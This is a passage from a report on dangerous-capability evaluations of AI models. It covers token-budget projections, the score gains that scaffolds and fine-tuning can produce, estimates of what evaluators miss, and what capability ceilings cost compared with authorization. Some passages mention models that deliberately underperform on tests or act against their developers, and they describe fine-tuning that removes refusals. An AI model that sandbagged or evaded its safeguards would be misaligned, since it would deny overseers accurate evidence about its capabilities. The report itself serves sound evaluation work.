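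The same article reports that an AISI study of The Last Ones found no plateau, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues reused data from that study but found that two of five models had levelled off. They added a newer model and used their own definition of a plateau, so whether a curve counts as flat depends partly on the definition used.

### Projecting past the largest test

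Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks safety tests use far too little compute. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, he says the tests typically cost less than $100, whereas a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much.

He also considers models that work on a task for months. The only way to be sure what such a model can do after a month is to run it for a month, which would use up all 20 business days the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. If there is a plateau, it may be beyond any budget evaluators can test before release.

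In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that safety evaluations project how models would perform with larger amounts of inference compute. He also asks evaluators to replace single scores with curves of performance against compute, and he wants developers' safety frameworks to allow for realistic high-compute use.

AISI's finding that each doubling adds about the same number of points gives the simplest way to do this. On a logarithmic scale, such a curve is a straight line. If a model scores y₀ at budget B₀ and gains b points per tenfold increase, its projected score at budget B is

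y(B) = y₀ + b × log₁₀(B / B₀).

Suppose the best configuration in the hacking example solved 40% of the tasks with 5 million tokens and 46% with 50 million. The slope b is then 6, and the projected score at 5 billion tokens is 46 + 6 × 2, or 58%, just under the danger threshold of 60%. But both scores come from a limited number of runs. Suppose the 46% is exact but the true slope could be anything from 4 to 8.

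| Token budget per task | Slope of 4 | Slope of 6 | Slope of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million (tested) | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 500 million | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| 5 billion | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| 50 billion | 58% | 64% | 70% |
| 5 trillion | 66% | 76% | 86% |

The projections are 4 points apart after one tenfold increase and 20 points apart after five. If the slope could be wrong by e points, the projection could be wrong by k × e points after k tenfold increases. Evaluators should therefore use the steepest plausible slope for a ceiling, and at a slope of 8 the model passes the danger threshold before 5 billion tokens.

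The error is much larger when evaluators ask what budget would make the model dangerous. The projected score reaches the threshold T at

B = B₀ × 10^((T − y₀)/b).

This is about 2.8 billion tokens with a slope of 8 and 158 billion, 56 times as many, with a slope of 4. A modest error in the slope could therefore determine whether the developer needs to worry about a criminal gang or only about a state.

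More runs would narrow the range of slopes, but they wouldn't show that the line stays straight. The line must eventually flatten, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, and a projection that ignores this overestimates the model, which is the safer error. A curve that steepens is more dangerous because the projection would then be too low. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 20 million would have recorded only failures and projected more of them. Counting how many of the 32 steps each run completed would have given them a slope, but the final steps might be harder than the earlier ones.

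A single run also could not use the 5 trillion tokens in the last row in a useful amount of time. At 10,000 tokens a second, it would take about 16 years. An attacker would have to run many copies of the model in parallel, and a slope measured on single long runs may not apply to parallel runs.

In an illustration from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker could instead use the 50 million tokens for 25 runs of 2 million each. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. But if the model always solves five tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest, 25 runs would do no better than one. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if they record how often the model solves each task, because the average success rate is 5% in both.

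AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question. Statistical methods for unfinished runs may help. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents a method for predicting an upper bound on how many interactions an agent will need to complete a task, even though a limited budget cuts some runs short. The method treats the time to success in those runs as unknown, and the paper proves a guarantee about how often the bounds hold over a series of tasks.

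A safety ceiling needs the opposite bound, the smallest number of interactions with which an attack might succeed. A guarantee that holds for most tasks would also be inadequate if a dangerous task were the exception. Lotan and colleagues tested their method on software engineering, question answering with retrieved documents, and instruction following, so how it would work on attacks is unknown.

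### A ceiling with a stated budget

Cerruti's May 2026 post *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* argues that a large enough payoff can justify a very large attack budget. An attacker can spend the money on thousands of variants of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and put more compute into the promising ones. Cerruti proposes that evaluators assess risk at several levels of attacker effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim applies.

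For a ceiling, the main condition is a budget. Let C(B) be the configurations in C that use no more than B tokens in total on one target, including tokens spent on parallel copies. The developer would claim only that

S(m, c) < T for every c in C(B).

To support this claim, evaluators can add the projected gain from a larger budget to the earlier test. If M is the best score at the tested budget B₀ and b is the steepest plausible slope, the condition becomes

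M + b × log₁₀(B / B₀) + d < T,

where d is now a margin for everything except the budget, such as scaffolds that the evaluators didn't find. In the example, M is 46, b is 8 and T is 60. If the evaluators keep the whole margin of 10 points for these other gaps, 4 points remain for a larger budget. That covers an increase of 10^(4/8), or about 3.2 times, so the ceiling holds up to 158 million tokens. With a margin of 5 points, it would hold up to 667 million. The model passed the original test with 4 points to spare, but those points cover only a small increase in the attacker's budget.

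Developers still have to decide how large B should be. Irregular's measure of cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, can help. It is high when the budget per run is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point to avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

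The budget per run that gives the lowest cost per success is a reasonable choice for a criminal who can pick among many targets, because such an attacker can look for the cheapest successes. It is too low for a state that needs access to one particular network and will pay several times that cost. For that attacker, evaluators should keep raising the budget until the score stops rising or their money runs out, then project the score at larger budgets.

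The choice of B also goes out of date as prices fall. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A ceiling measured at a budget of 158 million tokens would still be correct for that budget, but many more people could afford to exceed the budget. A developer that hosts its model can limit the tokens each customer uses, although an attacker may open several accounts or save the results of one run and continue in another. Once the weights are public, nobody can enforce B.

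## Can evaluators find the strongest scaffold, tools and fine-tuning?

A token budget is a single number, so evaluators can raise it step by step and plot the results. They can't do this with scaffolds, tools or training methods, because these don't lie on a scale from weakest to strongest. In the hacking example, the 10-point margin has to cover whatever a cleverer team would have added to the evaluators' 46%.

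MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do, so a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Someone may later elicit the ability with more training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model.

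Part of this argument rests on logic alone, since an untried method may always do better. Evaluators could still set a ceiling by adding a margin to the best tested score M. To choose that margin, they need evidence of how large the gap g between M and the true maximum M* tends to be.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Starace cites a smaller gap on a software engineering benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

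The 66-point rise started from the benchmark's initial result of 5%, which was not the best score a determined team could get. The rise is therefore evidence of how much a light test can miss. No reasonable margin would cover a gap that large, but a ceiling depends on how much improvement is still possible after a thorough test.

Barnett and Thiergart also worry about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up skills from the text it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails tests of several component skills might learn the missing parts during an attack. A model may also deliberately underperform. That would lower M without lowering what the model can do, so the margin would have to cover that difference too.

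### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two scaffolds on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses (its word for scaffolds), both at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

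| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter configuration also cost slightly less, about $23,500 compared with $26,100. Evaluators who kept the Standard harness and paid for more reasoning would have missed most of the available gain.

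OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move, and gradually lost the record of what it had tried. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

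ARC Prize chose a minimal scaffold for the Standard harness that treats every company's model alike, so that readers can compare them. It did not intend the harness to find a model's maximum. A ceiling based on the Standard score would have been 37 points too low here, before adding any margin. The missing features were not secret, since OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. A developer testing its own model should know to turn them on, but an outside evaluator with one generic scaffold might not.

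Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company is describing its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if both runs used the same games.

### Scaffolds that changed little

Better-known scaffolds don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these commercial coding agents, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models, with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR measured the length of task that each combination of model and scaffold could complete, then resampled the results to see how much of any difference could be due to chance.

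Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples. METR's Triframe scaffold has several copies of the model propose and rate each action. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of the resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

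METR did not search for the best possible version of either product. Both are designed mainly for work with a human user, but METR's tasks don't involve one, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help. METR thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

A March 2024 study by METR tried to measure how much extra elicitation adds to a model that already works as an agent. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. The raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, solved about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's further training raised this by 26 points, to about 30%.

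METR then spent considerable effort on its own improvements, rewriting prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. Together these changes brought the score to 38%, a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant. Both scores had an error of about 6 points either way, so if the errors were independent, the gain could have been anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

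METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically after its model has had competent training for such work, but still expected substantial room for improvement. The task sample is a poor basis for a safety margin. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight, while cybersecurity had only two tasks and 2% of the weight. METR chose tasks partly because its agents could sometimes solve them, which may have exaggerated the gains. It also lacked full access to GPT-4's weights, so a better-equipped team might have achieved larger gains.

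A better scaffold seems most likely to produce large improvements when the old one does not give the model something it needs, such as the record of its own reasoning. A plain ReAct loop may already supply most of what a model needs, in which case a more polished scaffold changes little. That would make a ceiling easier to establish, because evaluators can look for missing features, but it would not help them find a method that nobody has thought of.

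### Models that write scaffolds for other models

Evaluators can also have a model do the search. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian and colleagues gave a "builder" model a workspace, 195 labelled practice questions and access to a weaker "target" model. The builder could write any scaffold, test it on the practice questions, study the errors and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions. All questions came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want.

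Of the 72 completed runs, 57 used GPT-5.4-mini as the target. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four benchmarks. All 57 scaffolds raised that score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% at best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a scaffold, so writing a good scaffold helped more than switching to the larger model.

When Claude Opus 4.7 built the scaffolds, the average score rose from 71.1% at low reasoning effort to 85.6% at the highest. The number of times a builder checked its work against the practice questions had almost no relation to the final score. Evaluators who want a high M should therefore use their strongest available model at its highest effort. They should also repeat the process, because identical setups sometimes produced scores as much as 20 points apart.

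Even so, none of the 57 runs matched the 93.9% that GPT-5.4-mini scored with a scaffold people had designed for such questions. The overall shortfall was only 2.7 points, well within a 10-point margin. But on one of the four benchmarks, the human design scored 98% and the best builder averaged 84%, so a margin based on the overall average would have been too small for that skill.

With the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash as the target, scaffolds raised the average score from 76.1% to 87.1% but lowered performance in 9 of 20 builder-benchmark comparisons. Nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark with a pattern that builders could turn into rules. Extra instructions and rules sometimes caused errors on tasks the model already did well.

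It is also unclear whether the highest scores measure the model's ability or the scaffold's. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. If a scaffold answers most of the questions, another weak model might score almost as well with it. An attacker wouldn't care which component supplied the answer, but a developer that attributed the danger to the weights would misidentify its source. The method also needs practice questions with known answers, which are much easier to collect for hacking than for building a biological weapon.

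### What fine-tuning recovers

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities a model already has or teach new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal way to separate the two. The difference matters for a ceiling because an attacker might reach an existing ability with a good prompt, while teaching a new one may require data the attacker doesn't have.

The most informative recent experiment is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, because OpenAI tried to imitate a well-funded attacker. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to training that removed refusals and to web browsing. Their biology training data combined public and internal datasets with laboratory protocols into which OpenAI o3 had inserted errors.

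Neither source of improvement helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a browser, but afterward it still didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Other methods also helped little, including imitation of successful runs by a stronger model and a scaffold that let gpt-oss choose among several possible actions at each step.

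Fine-tuning and scaffolding therefore gave similarly small gains in cybersecurity, at least for a model already trained extensively as an agent. The biology result doesn't show how fine-tuning compares with prompting, because the researchers put less effort into prompting alone. A skilled jailbreaker might have achieved much of the gain that came from the anti-refusal training.

OpenAI had also roughly halved several sources of biology data in gpt-oss's training set before release, so attackers might be able to restore the lost knowledge. Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which had not lost this data, and it performed about as well in biology as gpt-oss. This is some evidence that restoring the data would not easily improve gpt-oss, but the researchers did not retrain it on the missing documents.

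### A ceiling for stated attackers and a stated period

Defenders of the ceiling can accept that M* is unknowable for all possible methods, because they don't need such a broad claim. Let C(a, t) be the configurations that attackers of type a could build before date t. The developer claims only that

S(m, c) < T for every c in C(a, t).

This restricts the gap to methods those attackers could find in that time. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly relates elicitation to an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Clymer's comparison between a red team and lone-wolf terrorists is an argument for this kind of claim.

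Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators might have advantages such as fine-tuning access or a model without safety training. They lose these advantages if attackers obtain the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights. They also think current tests very probably miss important abilities.

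A ceiling for amateurs is therefore easier to defend than one for states, whose best methods may be classified. Published tests often involve little effort by a state's standards. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research. But a capable state may have little reason to spend years working on a model that does nothing its own experts can't do. It has more reason to do so if the model offers a new ability or makes attacks much cheaper.

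The narrower claim doesn't cover a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human evaluator has found, so the skill of human attackers doesn't bound what it could do. Barnett and Thiergart consider this the more serious failure.

Outsiders can't judge even the claim about human attackers without knowing how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) states that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, described earlier, found such details for only three of eight developers.

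The three disclosures are also hard to compare. Anthropic counted the best of five attempts on some biology questions and used automatic summaries in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges. Google DeepMind tested machine-learning research with either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. None of the entries includes an estimate of how much the tests missed, which the margin d is supposed to cover.

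### Can independent teams put a number on the margin?

One way to estimate what evaluators missed is to have two teams work separately and compare which tasks they solve. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If team 1 solves n₁ tasks, team 2 solves n₂, and both solve k of the same ones, the estimated number of solvable tasks is

N = n₁ × n₂ / k.

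Suppose the original team solves 46 of the 100 hacking tasks, a new team solves 42, and 34 tasks are solved by both. The original team solved 34 of the new team's 42 tasks, or 81%. If it also solved 81% of all the solvable tasks, about 57 tasks are solvable. Together the teams solved 54, so about 3 solvable tasks remain unsolved. The estimated maximum of 57 is 11 points above the original score of 46, slightly more than the 10-point margin.

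Real scaffolds can differ by this much. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five human-designed scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 147 software issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by every scaffold. An evaluator who tested only the best scaffold would have missed 37 issues, a quarter of its score. In the hacking example, a gap of a quarter of 46 would again be more than 11 points.

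Some of those 37 may be luck, since a second run of the same scaffold would probably also have solved a few new issues. Combining five scaffolds also takes more computation, but hackers can usually tell which attempt worked, so for them the combination is a realistic configuration. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found a similar effect. The top scaffolds each corrected an average of 83% of the target model's original errors, and between them they corrected 97%.

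The two-team formula probably gives too low a number. It assumes the teams' successes are independent, but both teams will tend to solve the easy tasks and will have read the same research. This makes their lists overlap more, which raises k and lowers N. The estimate also omits tasks that require a technique neither team knows.

A developer could instead bring in one team after another until the best score hardly rises. Suppose the first team reaches 46% and the next three raise the best score to 50%, 52% and 53%. The gains halve each time, from 4 points to 2 to 1, and if that continued, all future teams together would add only 1 more point. A 3-point margin above 53% might look generous.

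A record becomes harder to beat with every attempt, even when it is still far below what the best method would achieve. If teams are equally skilled and work independently, and ties are negligible, the next team has a 1 in 5 chance of beating the best of four. After 19 teams, the chance falls to 1 in 20. These odds don't measure how far the next team would exceed the record.

The Astra results show how such projections can go wrong. With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum in three steps added 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. If later gains had kept shrinking at the rate of the last two, the score would have levelled off at about 73%. With the other harness, the same model reached 98.6% at maximum effort. These were settings rather than separate teams, but they show that gains can shrink within one approach while a different approach adds much more. McFadyen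 and colleagues say the flat scores on HealthBench may likewise partly reflect a scaffold that doesn't suit the task.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute ceilings. Starace cites research by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the models' rank order stable. This supports OpenAI's decision to compare gpt-oss with o3 under similar conditions. Evaluators still need a margin, because a new scaffold could raise both models past the danger threshold without changing their order.

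If gains shrink across several independent teams, developers can justify a numerical margin for more work of the same kind by attackers no more skilled than those teams, but not for a new kind of method. A margin large enough to cover the Naptime result would be 66 points, so with a threshold of 60%, even a model that scored zero would fail. Developers would do better to set the margin d for methods known on the test date, name those methods, and repeat the assessment when a substantially different one appears.

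## What each strategy costs

A developer pays for one large assessment of each model under a ceiling, and a smaller amount for each configuration under authorization. Both strategies use computation and expert labour, take time, and can lead to a wrong decision. The cost of computation is the easiest to estimate because AISI has published what its hacking runs cost.

### A ceiling test for $3,550

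The 355 runs in AISI's capture-the-flag protocol, five on each of 71 tasks, can use at most

71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens per model.

At the limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI put the average cost of a run at around $10 and the maximum below $60. The 355 runs would cost about $3,550 at the average, or less than $21,300 if every run cost the maximum. These prices come from a subset of AISI's tasks and from models released up to November 2025, so a newer model may cost more. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 on easy challenges and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

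Evaluators looking for a ceiling have to try more than one configuration. Running the whole protocol on 20 combinations of scaffold, tools and fine-tuning takes 7,100 runs and costs about $71,000.

Larger token budgets are a bigger expense. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so the cost of each extra point doubles each time. The table adds costs to the earlier projection of 6 points per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that cost is proportional to the token limit.

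| Token limit per run | Average cost per run | Cost of 355 runs | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $10 | $3,550 | 46% |
| 500 million | $100 | $35,500 | 52% |
| 5 billion | $1,000 | $355,000 | 58% |

The costs in the last two rows are somewhat high, because a run that succeeds early doesn't use its whole budget.

An attacker can put all its money into one target, but evaluators need many runs on many tasks. The determined state Brown describes could spend $10 million on inference for a single task. Evaluators who spent that much on each of the 355 runs would spend $3.55 billion, and even one such run per task would cost $710 million.

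Matching the spending of smaller attackers is also too expensive. The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes non-state attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Some of that would go to people and equipment, but if even a tenth went to tokens, matching it on every run would cost €35.5 million. Above a few thousand dollars per run, evaluators will usually have to project the score instead of measuring it.

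### Two problems for $20,000, five for $220,000

Further discoveries can become expensive, as a recent example from mathematics shows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve a problem, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the argument. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

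The researchers also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. They put the cost of the original run, which solved two problems, at roughly $20,000. All attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, including those two. On these figures, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

The figure for the original run is probably too low. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. At the correct prices, the run comes to $36,000 to $38,000. The score of two out of 68 is still correct, since those solutions cost $218 and $247, both under the limit. But Astra also solved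 the third problem in the original run, so the remaining $180,000 or so added only two new solutions, at about $90,000 each.

Even this is only a rough price for a discovery. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI warns that the results of the extra attempts are not a benchmark score, because the budgets, the agent's setup and the number of attempts varied. Some of the money also went on problems Astra had already solved, including one it solved in all six attempts. The results can't be used to plot solutions against spending.

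The last two solutions cost only $363 and $617, but Astra also made 172 failed attempts on 56 other problems. Evaluators have to pay for the failures too, because they don't know in advance which tasks a model can solve.

Each of the last two problems was solved in one of three attempts. If the true success rate is one in three, a single attempt fails 67% of the time, while five attempts all fail only 13% of the time. Five runs per task, as in AISI's protocol, are therefore worth the extra cost, although three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate well.

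Developers who report only their successes make discoveries look cheaper than they are. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra and acknowledged failing on other major problems. OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried or what the failures cost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Outsiders need both numbers to work out what an attacker would have to spend per success.

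Spending $220,000 also left some solvable problems unsolved. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed solutions from any source to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The additional solutions may have come from other models or people, so they don't show what Astra could have done with more money.

### Up to 127,800 runs for authorization

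Giving each of the 360 configurations in the earlier example the full 355 runs would take 127,800 runs. At $10 each, they would cost about $1.28 million.

Few developers would need to authorize all 360 configurations. A company that sells one fixed product can authorize a single configuration for $3,550, without searching for a stronger one. The cost is high only if customers want a wide choice of configurations.

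Evaluators can also get results for several token budgets from the same run. To draw their curves, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. If a run succeeds after 8 million tokens, it counts as a success for a limit of 10 million and a failure for a limit of 5 million. One set of long runs can cover all four token budgets in the example, which reduces the 360 configurations to 90.

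This works only if the model would behave the same way under a smaller limit. Astra had a tool that reported its remaining budget, but the pricing error made the tool show about $140 left when Astra had already spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if it had seen the true figure.

Testing only the strongest configurations, those with the most tools and the largest budget for each combination of scaffold and safeguard setting, requires even fewer tests. Evaluators could also test a random sample of configurations.

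| What evaluators test | Configurations | Runs | Cost at $10 per run | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every configuration separately | 360 | 127,800 | $1,278,000 | Dangers that the tasks don't measure |
| Largest budget only, with smaller budgets read from the same runs | 90 | 31,950 | $319,500 | A model that works differently under a smaller limit |
| A random tenth | 36 | 12,780 | $127,800 | Any dangerous configuration outside the sample |
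| Strongest corners | 18 | 6,390 | $63,900 | A configuration that is more dangerous with fewer tools |

The first total is an overestimate, since runs with small budgets cost less than $10. The last column lists what each method adds. The cheaper methods can also miss dangers that the tasks don't measure.

A random sample is a poor way to find a rare danger. If only one of the 360 configurations is dangerous, a sample of 36 misses it 90% of the time. If ten are dangerous, the sample misses all of them about 34% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a single dangerous configuration, evaluators would have to test 342, only 18 fewer than the full set. The developer can avoid this risk by authorizing only the 36 configurations that evaluators tested, but its customers then can't use the other 324.

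Corner tests cost half as much as the sample and cover the configurations most likely to be dangerous. They are the better choice for hacking, and evaluators could spend some of the savings on testing a few configurations with fewer tools.

### Expert labour

Labour can easily cost more than computation. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a PhD or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used, and three years of relevant work. The code doesn't give labour costs, so the following estimates assume $1,000 per person per day.

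Evaluators looking for a ceiling also have to read the failed runs. If a model succeeds in 46% of its 355 runs, about 192 fail. At 15 minutes each, reading them takes 48 hours, or six working days. For 20 combinations with similar scores, the reading takes 120 days and costs $120,000, compared with $71,000 for the computation.

Authorization needs less of this work. If a bug in the authorized scaffold cuts off the model's instructions, it will also cut them off when an attacker uses the scaffold, so evaluators don't need to fix it. They still have to attack the safeguards, and someone has to write the specifications, maintain the access controls and review requests for changes.

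The comparison changes when people have to grade the answers. A program can check whether a model found the hidden string in a hacking task, but a plan for a laboratory procedure may need an expert reader. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three reviewers for each submission. That is roughly 20 to 29 reviews per system, and the organisers have to repeat the work for each new system. At the same rate, 360 configurations would need roughly 7,000 to 10,500 reviews.

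Automatic checking can replace some of this labour, but it may require much more work from the model. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a result that nobody had yet written in Lean. If a test requires a Lean proof, a model may find the right answer but fail because it uses up its budget formalising it. A safety test would then understate the model's capability.

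### Delay

The EU code's guide for most evaluations is at least 20 business days, which includes designing or adapting a test, fixing it, running it and analysing the results. More computers can shorten only part of that time. Evaluators can carry out all 355 runs at once, but they can't split one long run among several machines, and Astra's longest successful attempt took 84 hours.

Finding independent evaluators can take another four weeks. A developer that can't find a qualified one may rely on its own tests if it began searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The search can overlap with the model's development, so it doesn't have to delay the release.

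Authorization may make customers wait for every change, while a ceiling makes them wait only for the assessment itself. If a developer makes one change a week and each takes four weeks to assess, about four assessments will be under way at any time. A fix for a hole in a filter would also wait four weeks, during which attackers could use the hole.

Most repeat assessments should take less than 20 days, because the evaluators already have their tasks and software. The code also lets developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A developer that wants to change its product frequently therefore has a good reason to automate its tests, even if the computation is cheap.

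### Two kinds of wrong decision

A developer that uses one ceiling for every customer may restrict harmless uses because of a configuration that few people could afford. Suppose a model solves 22% of hacking tasks when run in a cheap support tool, and passes the danger threshold of 60% only when a run costs $10 million. If the developer withholds the model from everyone, it protects against a state that could afford such a run, but also takes away the support tool.

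McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results across a range of budgets. Scores at large budgets are evidence of what well-funded attackers could do, and scores at small budgets show what almost anyone could do. A developer can use both when deciding which customers to restrict.

The objection that a ceiling can be too strict for ordinary customers is weaker at the budgets AISI tested. A run of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, which many amateurs can afford. If a model passes the danger threshold at that price, a large token budget alone doesn't make a restriction excessive. The necessary skills and equipment may still be scarce. The objection is stronger when a model becomes dangerous only after fine-tuning with a developer's private software.

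An authorized list can fail in the other direction, by including a dangerous combination that nobody tested. In the example, testing all 360 configurations costs about $1.15 million more than testing a random 36. Suppose there is a 1% chance that exactly one of the 360 is dangerous. The sample would miss it 90% of the time, so the developer has a 0.9% chance of authorizing it by mistake. Full testing is worth the extra money if the expected harm from that mistake is more than

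$1.15 million / 0.009 = about $128 million.

A cost of $128 million may far exceed the possible harm from a support tool with no access to other systems, but it is not extreme for a hacking agent that could disable a hospital network or a power supply. The developer would save money by testing the corners first and running the remaining tests only if the results were close to the threshold.

Developers are likely to notice excessive restrictions sooner than missing ones, because customers complain or leave when they can't use a product, while a dangerous combination may go unnoticed until someone uses it in an attack. A developer that adjusts its rules only in response to complaints will gradually loosen them, even if the original rules were about right.

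### How often configurations change

The frequency of changes largely determines which strategy is cheaper. If the developer repeats its ceiling assessment n times a year at a cost of F, it pays

n × F.

With authorization, it pays a yearly cost E for access controls and a cost f for each assessment. If it starts with a configurations and makes k changes a year, the total is

E + (a + k) × f.

Suppose a ceiling assessment takes $71,000 of computation and 200 person-days, 120 of them spent reading failures. At $1,000 per person-day, the total cost F is $271,000. The developer repeats the assessment after six months to cover new methods, so it pays $542,000 a year. For authorization, suppose the access controls cost $100,000 a year and the developer starts with three configurations. Assessing each one takes $3,550 of computation and five person-days, so the cost per configuration f is $8,550.

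| Changes per year | Ceiling | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $542,000 | $143,000 |
| 50 | $542,000 | $553,000 |
| 500 | $542,000 | $4.4 million |

The two strategies cost the same at about 49 changes a year, or roughly one a week. A bank that runs one agent and updates it every six months would pay much less for authorization than for a ceiling. A company that lets thousands of customers write their own scaffolds would pay much less for a ceiling, and would find it impractical to assess every scaffold.

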